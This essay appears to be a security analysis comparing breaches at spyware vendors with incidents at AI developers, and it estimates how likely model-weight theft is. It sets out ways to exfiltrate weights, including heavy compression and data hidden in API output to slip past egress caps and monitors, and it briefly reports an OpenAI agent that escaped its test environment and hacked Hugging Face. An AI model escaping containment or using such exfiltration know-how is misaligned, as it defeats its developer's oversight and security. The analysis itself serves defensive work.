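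Breaches are far more common among companies that sell spyware to private buyers, often people who want to watch a partner and can get hold of the partner's phone. In *I've investigated 'stalkerware' for five years. Here's what I've learned*, TechCrunch reporter Whittaker counts at least 26 such operations since 2017 that were hacked or otherwise exposed the data they had collected. Some of the stolen data came to him from hacktivists, people who hack for a political cause. In 2026, a hacktivist used a bug in the website of a company called Struktura to take 536,000 customer records, which then appeared on a hacking forum, according to TechRadar's *Huge stalkerware data breach sees 500,000 records leaked by hacktivists*.

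The count of 26 is little evidence of how well anyone guards exploits. The exposed data was mostly victims' messages and photos, which these companies keep on servers that customers reach over the internet. The apps themselves are not secret, since anyone with a credit card can get one. Some of the 26 companies had no theft, only a server they had left open.

The table puts these cases beside the earlier ones.

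| Company | What it lost | Who got it | Core product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, 2014 | Source code, finished software, customer correspondence | The public | Yes |
| Hacking Team, 2015 | Source code, exploits, emails | The public | Yes |
| Cellebrite, 2017 | Customer logins, device data, some tools | A hacker and chat-room traders; later the public got some tools | In part |
| NSO, 2018 | Source code and finished products | An employee, whom police arrested before a sale | Yes |
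| Trenchant, 2022 to 2025 | Eight exploit components | A Russian broker and at least one customer | Yes |
| i-Soon, 2024 | Chats, contracts, manuals | The public | Apparently not |
| Intellexa, 2025 | Documents, training videos | Journalists | No |
| Struktura, 2026 | Customer records | Users of a hacking forum | No |

### How many vendors there are

The most thorough public count is *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, a market survey by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Its first edition maps 435 entities up to 2023. Dividing breaches by 435 would understate the breach rate for vendors, because only 49 of the entities are vendors, while 179 are individuals and 95 are investors. Another 20, including Trenchant, are suppliers, which sell exploits and other components.

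*Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) extended the survey to 2024 and raised the total to 561 entities. It added four vendors and ten suppliers but gave no new total for either, so the best available figures are sums from the two editions, 53 vendors and 30 suppliers. These may be slightly too high, because the new edition's 130 additions should have brought the total to 565, and four older entities therefore seem to have been dropped. One was Trenchant's parent, L3Harris, which the first edition had counted as an investor.

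The survey counts each registered company as a vendor, and one business can own several. The first edition's list has eight entries for the Russian firm Positive Technologies, five for NSO Group, and four for Hacking Team and its offshoot Grey Heron. Grouping the entries by business leaves about 25 firms, or 29 if the four newcomers are all independent. The grouped count is better for estimating how often vendors are breached, because a theft of Pegasus would be one breach of NSO, not five. Google's figure of about 40 surveillance vendors falls between 29 and 53.

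The survey excludes stalkerware and forensic tools, which require physical access to the phone, so Struktura and Cellebrite belong in neither count. Including Cellebrite's breach without adding all the other forensic companies would inflate the rate.

### The arithmetic

Gamma, Hacking Team and NSO are the three vendors in the survey publicly known to have lost core product. NSO counts because the thief took its code off the premises, even though the thief sold nothing. Trenchant is a fourth if suppliers are included.

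Converting these shares into yearly rates also requires knowing how long the companies existed. The Atlantic Council puts the average vendor's lifespan at about nine years.

| Companies counted | Number | Known losses | Share with a known loss | Company-years | Losses per company-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors, grouped by business | 29 | 3 | 10% | 261 | 1.1% |
| Vendors, as registered | 53 | 3 | 6% | 477 | 0.6% |
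| Vendors and suppliers, as registered | 83 | 4 | 5% | 747 | 0.5% |

Under the first row's assumptions, a vendor had about a 1.1% chance each year of a core-product theft that later became public. Over ten years, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.011)¹⁰, or about 11%.

The assumed lifespan of a vendor has only a modest effect on the estimated breach rate. In the three countries with the most vendors, the average period of activity ranges from 6.1 years in Italy to 10.1 in India. Applying these figures to all 29 firms gives annual breach rates of 1.7% and 1.0%, respectively. Both rates may be too high, because a business that owns several registered companies probably outlives most of them. Hacking Team, for example, has operated under its old and new names since 2003.

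Chance matters much more, because the count is only three. If thefts occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number is 0.6 to 8.8, which over 261 company-years is a yearly rate of 0.2% to 3.4% per company. Even this range is too narrow, because the thefts were not independent. Phineas Fisher carried out both the Gamma and the Hacking Team breaches, so the two outside break-ins on the list largely reflect one person's interest in the industry. If Fisher had taken up another cause in 2014, there might have been one known loss instead of three.

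Documents leak more often than code. Adding Intellexa's files and a sales catalogue leaked from Aglaya, an Indian vendor, brings the number of businesses with a known loss of some kind to at least five of 29, or 17%. The true figure is surely higher, because nobody keeps a complete list of leaked documents.

### Why the figure may be too high

Spyware companies have enemies that most businesses do not. Fisher attacked two of them for political reasons, and Cellebrite's hacker also gave a political reason for going public. A company with equally valuable secrets but fewer enemies should expect fewer such attacks. AI developers also have determined critics, but it is unclear whether many of them would commit a crime to get model weights.

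The list of vendors is also biased toward companies that have had a breach. The Atlantic Council started with the firms that had received the most public attention, and it accepts leaked documents as evidence that a company sells spyware. Graham and colleagues say that the only two resellers in the first edition were identified through Hacking Team's stolen files. A breach can therefore put a company on the list, while a careful vendor that has never had one may be missing. If there are 58 vendors instead of 29, and the missing ones were never breached, the true breach rate is half the rate calculated from the list.

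Writers add to the problem by returning to the same few stories. Hacking Team is an obvious example of a famous vendor that lost its code, but it is famous in large part because of the breach. One way to avoid this bias is to choose companies for a reason unrelated to breaches and then count how many had a theft. The US government's Entity List, which restricts trade with the firms on it, serves fairly well because officials added vendors to it for trafficking in hacking tools. By 2023 it included companies from five businesses in the survey: NSO, Candiru, Intellexa, Positive Technologies and the Singaporean supplier COSEINC. Of the five, only NSO is publicly known to have lost core product. That is 20%, but a sample of five is too small to show that the real share differs from 10%.

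### Why it may be far too low

Some of the errors on this side come from how company lifespans were recorded. Graham and colleagues assumed that a company was still operating if they found no sign that it was active in 2024 and no sign that it had closed. Any of these companies that had already closed add years to the data in which there was nothing left to steal.

Small firms also leave few traces. Vendor names in the survey last 4.5 years on average, and Candiru changed its name four times in nine years. The company registers of Israel and India, two of the countries with the most vendors, provide little or no information. A ten-person exploit vendor that lost everything in a breach could close, reopen under another name and tell only its customers, which are often intelligence agencies and would have their own reasons to keep quiet.

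The table's biggest omission is thefts that the victim never discovered. Every core-product theft in the table came to light because the thief or a buyer did something that exposed it. The table's rate is therefore the true rate multiplied by the share of thefts that become public. If that share is one in five, the table's rate of 1.1% a year means a true rate of nearly 6%. If it is one in twenty, the true rate is about 23%, and most vendors would lose their product within three years.

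Nobody knows the share, and a single number would be misleading anyway, because it depends on what the thief wants.

### What activists, sellers and states leave behind

Activists want an audience, so most of their successful thefts probably become public, but some may not. Cellebrite's hacker told Motherboard that without Western governments' recent stance "no-one would have known but us" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Cellebrite hack*). The hacker may have been boasting, but Cellebrite had disclosed nothing before Motherboard's story, and the files had reportedly been circulating already.

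The count of breaches by activists is probably close to complete. One determined person took nearly everything from two of the best-known vendors within a year. The count shows how often successful thefts happen, but not an attacker's odds of success, because no one knows how many others tried and failed.

People who steal to sell are harder to count because they want secrecy, though they can be exposed when they approach a buyer or when the stolen goods resurface. The Coruna kit may have come from Williams's theft, which is already in the table, or from a separate theft whose only sign was that the kit turned up with someone who should not have had it. A theft sold to a more discreet buyer would have left no sign, so the two known insider thefts are a minimum.

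Criminal gangs almost never appear in the record as the intruders, and there is no published case of a gang breaking into a surveillance vendor to steal its exploits. The gangs that used Hacking Team's exploits and Coruna apparently got them second-hand. Perhaps gangs find ordinary fraud easier than stealing from professional hackers. A gang that did steal an exploit would also have good reason to keep the theft quiet and use the exploit for as long as it worked.

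If each AI developer had a 1.1% chance per year of suffering a theft that becomes public, the chance of at least one such theft among five developers over five years would be about one in four. That is high enough to justify serious spending on prevention. The estimate is a fair starting point for thefts by activists and employees, but it should not be used for thefts by states.

The table identifies no state as a thief, but this is very weak evidence that states stole nothing. Suppose states had stolen from 15 of the 29 vendors, and each theft had a 2% chance of becoming public. The chance that none became public would be 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%, compared with 100% if states had stolen nothing. Even the CIA admitted that it might not have noticed its own loss if nobody had published the files.

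Hints of a hidden breach occasionally surface. Google reported in August 2024 that APT29, the Russian group behind the FireEye breach, had probably used exploits identical or strikingly similar to ones from Intellexa and NSO. Google did not know how the group had obtained them. APT29 could have stolen them from the vendors, bought them from a broker or a former employee, or captured them from an attack on someone's phone. The flaws had already been patched, which makes capture or a cheap second-hand purchase more plausible than it would be for a fresh zero-day. A state that had copied a vendor's entire stock would probably avoid reusing recognisable code where Google could find it.

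## Thefts, leaks and break-ins at AI developers so far

AI developers have also had security incidents, and enough is public about them to compare them with the vendors' breaches. At least twice, a model's weights spread beyond the people its developer had chosen to share them with. In the other known cases, intruders or staff got trade secrets, business data or the use of a model, but no weights. No developer or government has publicly confirmed a theft of closed frontier weights, meaning the weights of a leading model that its developer does not share.

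### Two leaks of weights through authorised recipients

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta tried to get copies taken down, but the files kept circulating, and hobbyists were soon running the smaller models on laptops. The largest model had 65 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up about 130 gigabytes, less than half of what Phineas Fisher copied from Hacking Team's administrators.

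Whoever posted the link probably didn't have to break into anything, because Meta had already sent the files to many outsiders and was relying on a licence to restrain them. The leak does not seem to have worried Meta much, since five months later the company let almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2.

The French company Mistral lost weights in a similar way. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had put a watermark in the copy, a hidden mark that can help an owner recognise its files and find the source of a leak, but not get the files back.

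Both models were weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in the same month as the LLaMA leak. In both cases the files had already left the developer's systems, so the leaks are little evidence of how well a developer can guard weights on those systems. They also show how quickly the risk grows with the number of recipients. If each of 100 recipients independently had a 1% chance of leaking the files, the chance that at least one would leak them would be about 63%.

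### Trade secrets: a forum, a cloud account and a meeting room

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed new technology. The New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because its executives believed that no customer data was involved and that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

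The best-documented theft from an AI developer took place at Google at about the same time. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. These were secrets about how to train and run large models, and the charges did not involve any weights.

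While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told potential investors that he could adapt Google's designs to build an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

According to the original indictment, from March 2024, he avoided notice by pasting material into the Notes app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading those. Google questioned him in December 2023, about a year and a half after the first uploads. Unlike NSO and Trenchant, Google caught its thief itself, but by then he had already taken everything he was later convicted of stealing.

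In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend to benefit a foreign government or know that the theft will do so. According to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, the judge found too little evidence of either. Ding had applied for a Chinese government talent programme, but his known ties were to companies.

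On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervision. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that the judge also ordered him to pay Google's losses of just over $189,000 and fined him $25,000. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned his business network. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reports that the sanctions cover five Chinese entities.

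Ding's sentence was light compared with those given to vendors' employees. Yechiel Isakov of NSO got five years even though he never completed a sale, and Peter Williams of Trenchant got 87 months. Ding's is only one case, but an AI developer should not assume that fear of prison will do much to deter its staff.

The most recent case of this kind is still an accusation. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in the company's executive conference room in San Francisco. It was wrapped in toilet paper, and OpenAI concluded that it had been installed about two days earlier. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the criminal complaint against an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025. He allegedly had no authority to enter the room and had asked a workplace software tool about meeting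 rooms, calendars and where the executives sat. Security staff allegedly found a similar recorder in his bag on 5 October.

Authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October for allegedly hiding a recorder in a meeting room. Officials described it as an effort to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed weights, TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports. The engineer pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November. The recorder's contents were encrypted, so it is unclear what it captured, and nobody has publicly shown whom the recordings were for.

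Some people may try to get hired in order to steal. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing, quoted by Constantin, that it has been targeted by "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects to be again. Anthropic didn't say in the filing how many of these applicants were spies, and some may only have wanted the salary.

### Use of a model without its weights

In 2026 a few contractors got into Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. They worked for data-labelling vendors, which supply people to rate and test a model's answers. The contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model, and used it for purposes outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the incident, drawing on a risk report Anthropic published in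 August.

The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable through it for about two of them. During that time, the model ran without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April, cut off access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The company says nobody took weights or customer data or got into its core networks.

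For those two weeks, the contractors could use a very capable model with some of its safeguards missing, which is part of what someone who stole the weights could do. But Mythos Preview was still running on systems that Anthropic controlled, so the company could end the access as soon as it knew, which it could not do with a stolen copy. Anthropic's own monitoring apparently did not notice the contractors, so ending the access depended on someone outside the company disclosing it.

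The same report disclosed a much wider lapse, which was a failure of Anthropic's safeguards and not a break-in. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access to them and produced about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that would have sent suspicious requests for review.

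Anthropic later used another model to search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and most of the rest came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic conceded that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Outside vendors had vetted these 50,000 people, so a developer that counts only its own employees as insiders will badly underestimate how many people it has to trust.

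Tom's Hardware reported that outsiders reached Mythos with the help of a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Hackers first compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used. A group called Lapsus$ used this to break into Mercor and allegedly stole about four terabytes of data. The data revealed how Anthropic named and arranged its files, which helped the people who reached Mythos guess where the model was online. It is unclear whether this account describes a separate incident or the contractors' access. If it is right, the compromise of a supplier's software helped expose a restricted model at Anthropic, which may never have used that software itself.

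### Break-ins by security researchers

Security researchers carried out the two deepest known break-ins at AI developers in 2026 and reported what they found. The first became public in September, but Hacktron, the security firm responsible, dates it to 25 July in a passage quoted by Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). Rao (2026) notes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that the break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, through which companies pay outsiders to report flaws.

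Three Hacktron researchers took over several OpenAI employees' accounts for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. They did this by combining a bug in Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's public help forum, with a weakness in OpenAI's own login system. Through those accounts they reached an internal code repository, where they submitted a harmless change to prove they had access, and then stopped. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and had internal access less than 72 hours after they began.

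The break-in exposed staff accounts and some internal code. Nothing published suggests that the researchers reached model weights, but because they stopped, it is unknown how much further a thief could have gone with the same access. OpenAI fixed the problem about 14 hours after the report, according to Hacktron, and paid the team $6,500. It said the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse".

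That is a small reward for a way into one of the world's most valuable companies. Operation Zero's initial price for the first tool it bought from Williams was $240,000. The comparison is loose, because a working exploit is different from a one-time route into a company's network. But a less scrupulous finder might well have looked for a buyer who paid more.

The second break-in was at Anthropic. On 26 October, Cathedral, a security startup founded months earlier by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through third-party software for sales, personnel and IT (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages,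 some of which discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of its business systems. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with Claude. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company had shut off access the same day.

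Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious the incident was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications, did not disclose all of its testing and broke the rules of the bug-hunting programme. Cathedral says it followed research standards and kept its access to data to a minimum. Both have something to gain from their versions, because Cathedral is a new company that needs customers and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. They agree that an outsider got into real company systems. Cathedral's reported list of what it reached doesn't include weights.

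Business data like this could still help someone steal weights. Salary records and job offers might point a foreign intelligence service to employees who feel underpaid, and internal messages show who works on which model. At Hacking Team, Fisher got an administrator's password from a misplaced backup of the email server.

Anthropic had earlier exposed business data without a break-in. MediaPost reports that a wrong setting in the system that manages Anthropic's website left nearly 3,000 items, including draft blog posts, images and research papers, open to anyone. One draft revealed Mythos before the company had announced it. Anthropic blamed human error.

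Developers' own models may become another route to a breach. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* describes how an OpenAI agent escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face. That agent attacked another company, but agents that work inside a developer's network may already have some of the access an intruder would need.

### How much the lack of a confirmed theft proves

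No theft of closed weights has been confirmed, but this is limited evidence of good security, partly because the leading developers have held weights worth stealing for only a few years. Suppose five companies have each held such weights for four years, for a total of 20 company-years. If they lost weights as often as surveillance vendors are publicly known to lose their core product, about 1.1% a year, the chance of no theft in that time would still be 0.989²⁰, or about 80%.

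The same 20 company-years rule out only very high rates. If the rate of publicly known thefts were 14% a year for each company, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none. Much higher rates are unlikely, but a rate of 5%, or one close to zero, would be consistent with the record.

The absence of known thefts of leading models' weights is strongest as evidence against thefts by people who want attention. An activist who copied such weights would probably publish them, and the files would be easy to recognise, as Mistral's were, so probably no activist has succeeded. As with the surveillance vendors, the absence is much weaker evidence against thefts by people who sell privately, and almost no evidence against thefts by states. Chinese companies' large-scale distillation of American models is weak evidence that those companies, at least, did not have the original weights.

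A developer might also know of a theft and say nothing. OpenAI did not tell the public about the 2023 intrusion, which a newspaper revealed more than a year later. Anthropic disclosed the contractors' access about four months after learning of it. Neither incident involved weights. Because weights are a developer's most valuable asset, their theft would be harder to hide from investors and the government, but the developer would also have much stronger reasons to try to hide it.

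### The same ways in as at the vendors

Most of the routes into AI developers have a close match in the earlier cases.

| Incident | What it exposed | Way in | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Secrets | Internal messaging systems | Hacking Team, where Fisher took the emails |
| Google, 2022 to 2023 | Secrets | Employee's uploads to a private account | NSO, where Isakov got around a block on copying |
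| Meta, 2023, and Mistral, 2024 | Weights | Authorised recipients | Coruna, if a government customer lost it |
| Anthropic, website files, 2026 | Business data | Wrong setting | Hacking Team's databases without passwords |
| Anthropic, contractors, 2026 | Model access | Flaw exploited by suppliers' workers | The NSA, where Martin was a contractor |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Staff accounts, internal code | Public forum, then the login system | Hacking Team's device at the edge of its network |
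| OpenAI, recorder, 2026 | Possibly secrets | Device in a meeting room | None |
| Anthropic, Cathedral, 2026 | Business data | Third-party business software | FireEye, through SolarWinds |

Suppliers and other third parties were involved in incidents at AI developers more often than at surveillance vendors. They played a part in the leak at Mistral, the contractors' access, the Mercor breach and both break-ins by researchers. This may be because AI developers are far larger companies, with tens of thousands of outside workers and a lot of purchased software. Hacking Team had much less of both, and most of its weak points were internal.

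The insiders resemble each other more closely. Ding, like Isakov, used his ordinary access and found a simple way around the controls on copying. He took documents over months, much as Williams took exploits over years, and had plans for the documents before he left. Nobody has publicly accused an AI developer's employee of taking closed weights. Ding's method would not transfer easily to weights, because terabytes of data can't be pasted into a notes app as he did with Google's documents.

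The largest difference is how far the intruders got. Fisher went from a device at the edge of the network to the administrators' computers and then to the isolated source code. The known intruders at OpenAI and Anthropic completed only the first part of such an attack. The inner defences might have stopped them from going further, but those defences have not been publicly tested, because Hacktron stopped deliberately and Cathedral says it limited itself. Hacking Team's network was much weaker inside than outside, which an intruder who stopped at the edge would not have revealed.

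AI developers noticed trouble sooner in some cases. OpenAI's staff found the recorder within about two days, and Anthropic says it saw part of Cathedral's activity without being told. But Google took a year and a half to confront Ding, and Anthropic found the contractors only after a tip. Hacktron's researchers did not need to take much care to avoid detection, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI noticed them before they reported themselves.

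Attackers have also become faster. Fisher spent two weeks finding a flaw and another week preparing to use it. Hacktron's three researchers got from the public forum to internal code in less than three days, though Fisher worked without AI and the targets were different. Their work took at most nine person-days, well within the time RAND allows a single professional in class OC2. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) pointed out the irony that one developer's model had helped to break into another developer. AI developers are in effect selling tools that make it easier to attack them.

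## How AI developers and weights differ from vendors and exploits

An intruder who got as far inside an AI developer as Phineas Fisher got inside Hacking Team would still have to copy the weights out of the network. That is much harder than copying out an exploit because weights are so much larger. Other differences help the thief. Weights have to be kept on servers that are in use, and nobody can disable a stolen copy.

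### How long it takes to copy a model

The time it takes to copy a model over a network follows from a simple formula:

transfer time = parameters × bytes per parameter / permitted rate

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a network in a given time. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte (TB). If the limit is 10 gigabytes (GB) per day, a thief who used the whole allowance would need 100 days to copy the model. The 400 GB stolen from Hacking Team would have taken 40 days under the same limit. An exploit is small enough to copy out in minutes and fits on any drive.

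A cap on outbound data works even if nobody knows how the thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over the network. But the 100-day figure depends on its assumptions, and changing some of them shortens it drastically.

| What changes | Data to move | Rate | Time |
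|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 TB | 10 GB a day | 100 days |
| The model uses two bytes per parameter | 2 TB | 10 GB a day | 200 days |
| The thief compresses it to 1.15 bits per parameter | 144 GB | 10 GB a day | 14 days |
| The thief compresses it to 0.1 bits per parameter | 12.5 GB | 10 GB a day | 30 hours |
| The developer sets a higher cap | 1 TB | 1 TB a day | 1 day |
| Higher cap, and compression to 1.15 bits | 144 GB | 1 TB a day | 3.5 hours |
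| The thief uses a portable drive | 1 TB | 200 megabytes a second | 83 minutes |

The two compression levels come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but those compressed models still have to run fast, whereas a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. The researchers split a model's weights into small groups, replaced each group with the nearest entry in a short list of typical ones, and then compressed the remaining error in the same way. After unpacking the model, they trained it further to restore what it had lost.

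This worked well on Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. Compressing it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 lowered its score on a broad test of knowledge only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The repair took a billion tokens of training, compared with 7 trillion originally.

The evidence for larger models is weaker. A 7-billion-parameter version compressed to about 1.5 bits fell from 70.5% to 48.5% on a test where guessing scores about 25%. It had received only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain part of the drop. The 0.1-bit figure comes from a 70-billion-parameter model. Brown and colleagues measured only how closely its unpacked weights matched the originals, not whether the model still worked. They did find signs that larger models compress more easily. The 30-hour figure is therefore speculative, and a developer should plan for something like 14 days.

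The cap also has to let through the answers customers pay for. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, about 30 kilobytes. For 100 million users, that is 3 TB a day, three times the size of the example model. Language models can compress ordinary text to about a tenth of its size, which would reduce the traffic to 300 GB a day, still 30 times the 10 GB cap. A cap that strict therefore suits a model with few users, or one site among many. If each site has its own cap, a thief who got into ten data centres could take a tenth of the model from each and finish in ten days.

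Rinberg and colleagues tested a way to make the cap much stricter. A weaker model writes the reply to the customer, and the strong model only answers the weaker model's yes-or-no questions, using one bit per answer. With ten answers, the weaker model solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had failed but the strong model could solve, depending on the test. But much of the gain came from the weaker model's extra reasoning. On one set of school mathematics problems, it solved 23% of these problems with the strong model's answers and 19% when it answered its own questions. Customers who pay for the strong model would be unlikely to accept this as a substitute.

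On a busy service, a thief may not be able to use the whole allowance, because the developer can check that outgoing data looks like normal answers. Brown and colleagues model a thief who controls 200,000 accounts and hides stolen data in a tenth of the text they receive, which moves 600 megabytes a day. At that rate, a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each would take 16 years to copy, or about six months after 32-fold compression. If each account also receives one image a day, copying would take about four months without compression and four days with it.

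The benefit of a delay depends on how well the developer monitors its systems. The six-month copy succeeds 83% of the time if the developer has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day, and 15% of the time if that chance is 1%. FireEye's intruders went unnoticed for several months, which suggests that even skilled defenders cannot count on a 1% daily chance of detection.

Brown and colleagues assume that the thief cannot plug in a drive, but Yechiel Isakov at NSO and Peter Williams at Trenchant both could. The size of model weights therefore gives real protection against outsiders working over the network, but very little against an insider who can plug a drive into a machine that holds them.

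### Weights have to stay in use

Trenchant could keep its exploits on a network with no internet connection because they didn't have to be online before they were sold. A model earns money only while it is loaded on servers that answer requests, and each server needs the weights in usable form, so more customers require more copies. RAND's 2024 report considers weights in five settings: training, research, use by the company's own staff, public services and installations on customers' premises. In 2025, Thiergart said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights too, though she expected companies to end the practice.

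Many of the servers belong to other companies. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* reports that Anthropic has secured capacity from Amazon and Google and rents a large data centre tied to Elon Musk's operations. Google and Musk also develop competing models, so a developer may have to trust administrators who work for its rivals. Copies of the weights will probably spread further, since *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

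Weights are less exposed than exploits when customers use them. A vendor's customer sends the exploit to other people's phones, where Google or Kaspersky may capture it. Someone who asks a hosted model a question gets only the answer. But if a developer gives a customer the files themselves, they can leak, as Mistral's did.

The need to keep weights in use favours the attacker. Because an intruder needs only one complete copy, the developer has to guard every copy while keeping the service running. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could keep serving a model at all under SL5 protection.

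### A stolen model keeps working but falls behind

An AI developer cannot disable a stolen model with a patch the way Apple disabled Coruna on updated iPhones. The developer can improve its own model and close its security gaps, but the thief's copy will keep working as it did on the day of the theft.

A watermark can help trace a stolen copy of a model. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit code in one layer of a model, enough to record where and when the developer made that copy. The mark took a tenth of a second to add and survived further training. They did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it.

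The thief also needs computing power to run the model, but not always much. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 TB of memory, just enough to hold the trillion-parameter model in the example. One or two such servers could answer a criminal gang's questions. Serving millions of customers, or running thousands of copies as hackers or researchers, would take far more. This limits what a thief with few servers can do with the model, but would be little obstacle to a state or large company with its own data centres.

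Stolen weights also lose value over time. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms have made each unit of computing power about three times as effective every year, while developers have increased the computing power used to train their best models about fivefold a year. The result is a 15-fold yearly increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. At that rate, the best new models would have about twice the effective compute of the stolen model by the end of a 100-day transfer, and 225 times as much two years after the theft. The estimate for algorithms is based on models from 2012 to 2023, so the current rate may be quite different.

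How much this helps depends on what the thief wants the model for. A competitor that steals a model gains a lead that soon shrinks, unless it uses the model to speed up its own research. For a terrorist, the stolen model will be just as much help with a biological weapon in two years as it is today. Its usefulness for hacking falls between the two, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix the flaws it would exploit. Those fixes protect only people who install them, which Coruna's victims had not done.

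On balance, recovery is harder for an AI developer than for a vendor, because stolen weights lose only part of their value, and slowly.

### Richer, larger and harder to keep closed

AI developers can afford much better security than surveillance vendors. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand in October 2026. One per cent of that balance is more than the $1 billion that RAND sets as the upper limit for a single operation by the strongest class of attacker it considers. A developer with that much money could not reasonably blame a lack of funds for leaving an outdated device online, as Hacking Team did. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the secure buildings and vetted staff needed to defend against the most capable states can take years to put in place.

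A large workforce gives attackers more people to approach and more accounts to start from. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), far more than Hacking Team ever had. However, the number who can copy weights matters more than the total, and most employees presumably cannot.

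Growth makes it hard to keep that number low. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. A company growing this fast keeps adding data centres, suppliers and staff, so a review of who can reach the weights may be out of date within months. Hacking Team was growing much more slowly, yet it had overlooked a bridge into its isolated network.

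AI developers are also more open than surveillance vendors, which hide their customers and often change their names. Anthropic, for example, has applied to sell shares on the Nasdaq exchange. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes who controls the company and names its leaders. Investors need this information, but it may also help spies. Openness also helps security, because investors and outside researchers can press a developer to fix weaknesses that a secretive vendor could ignore.

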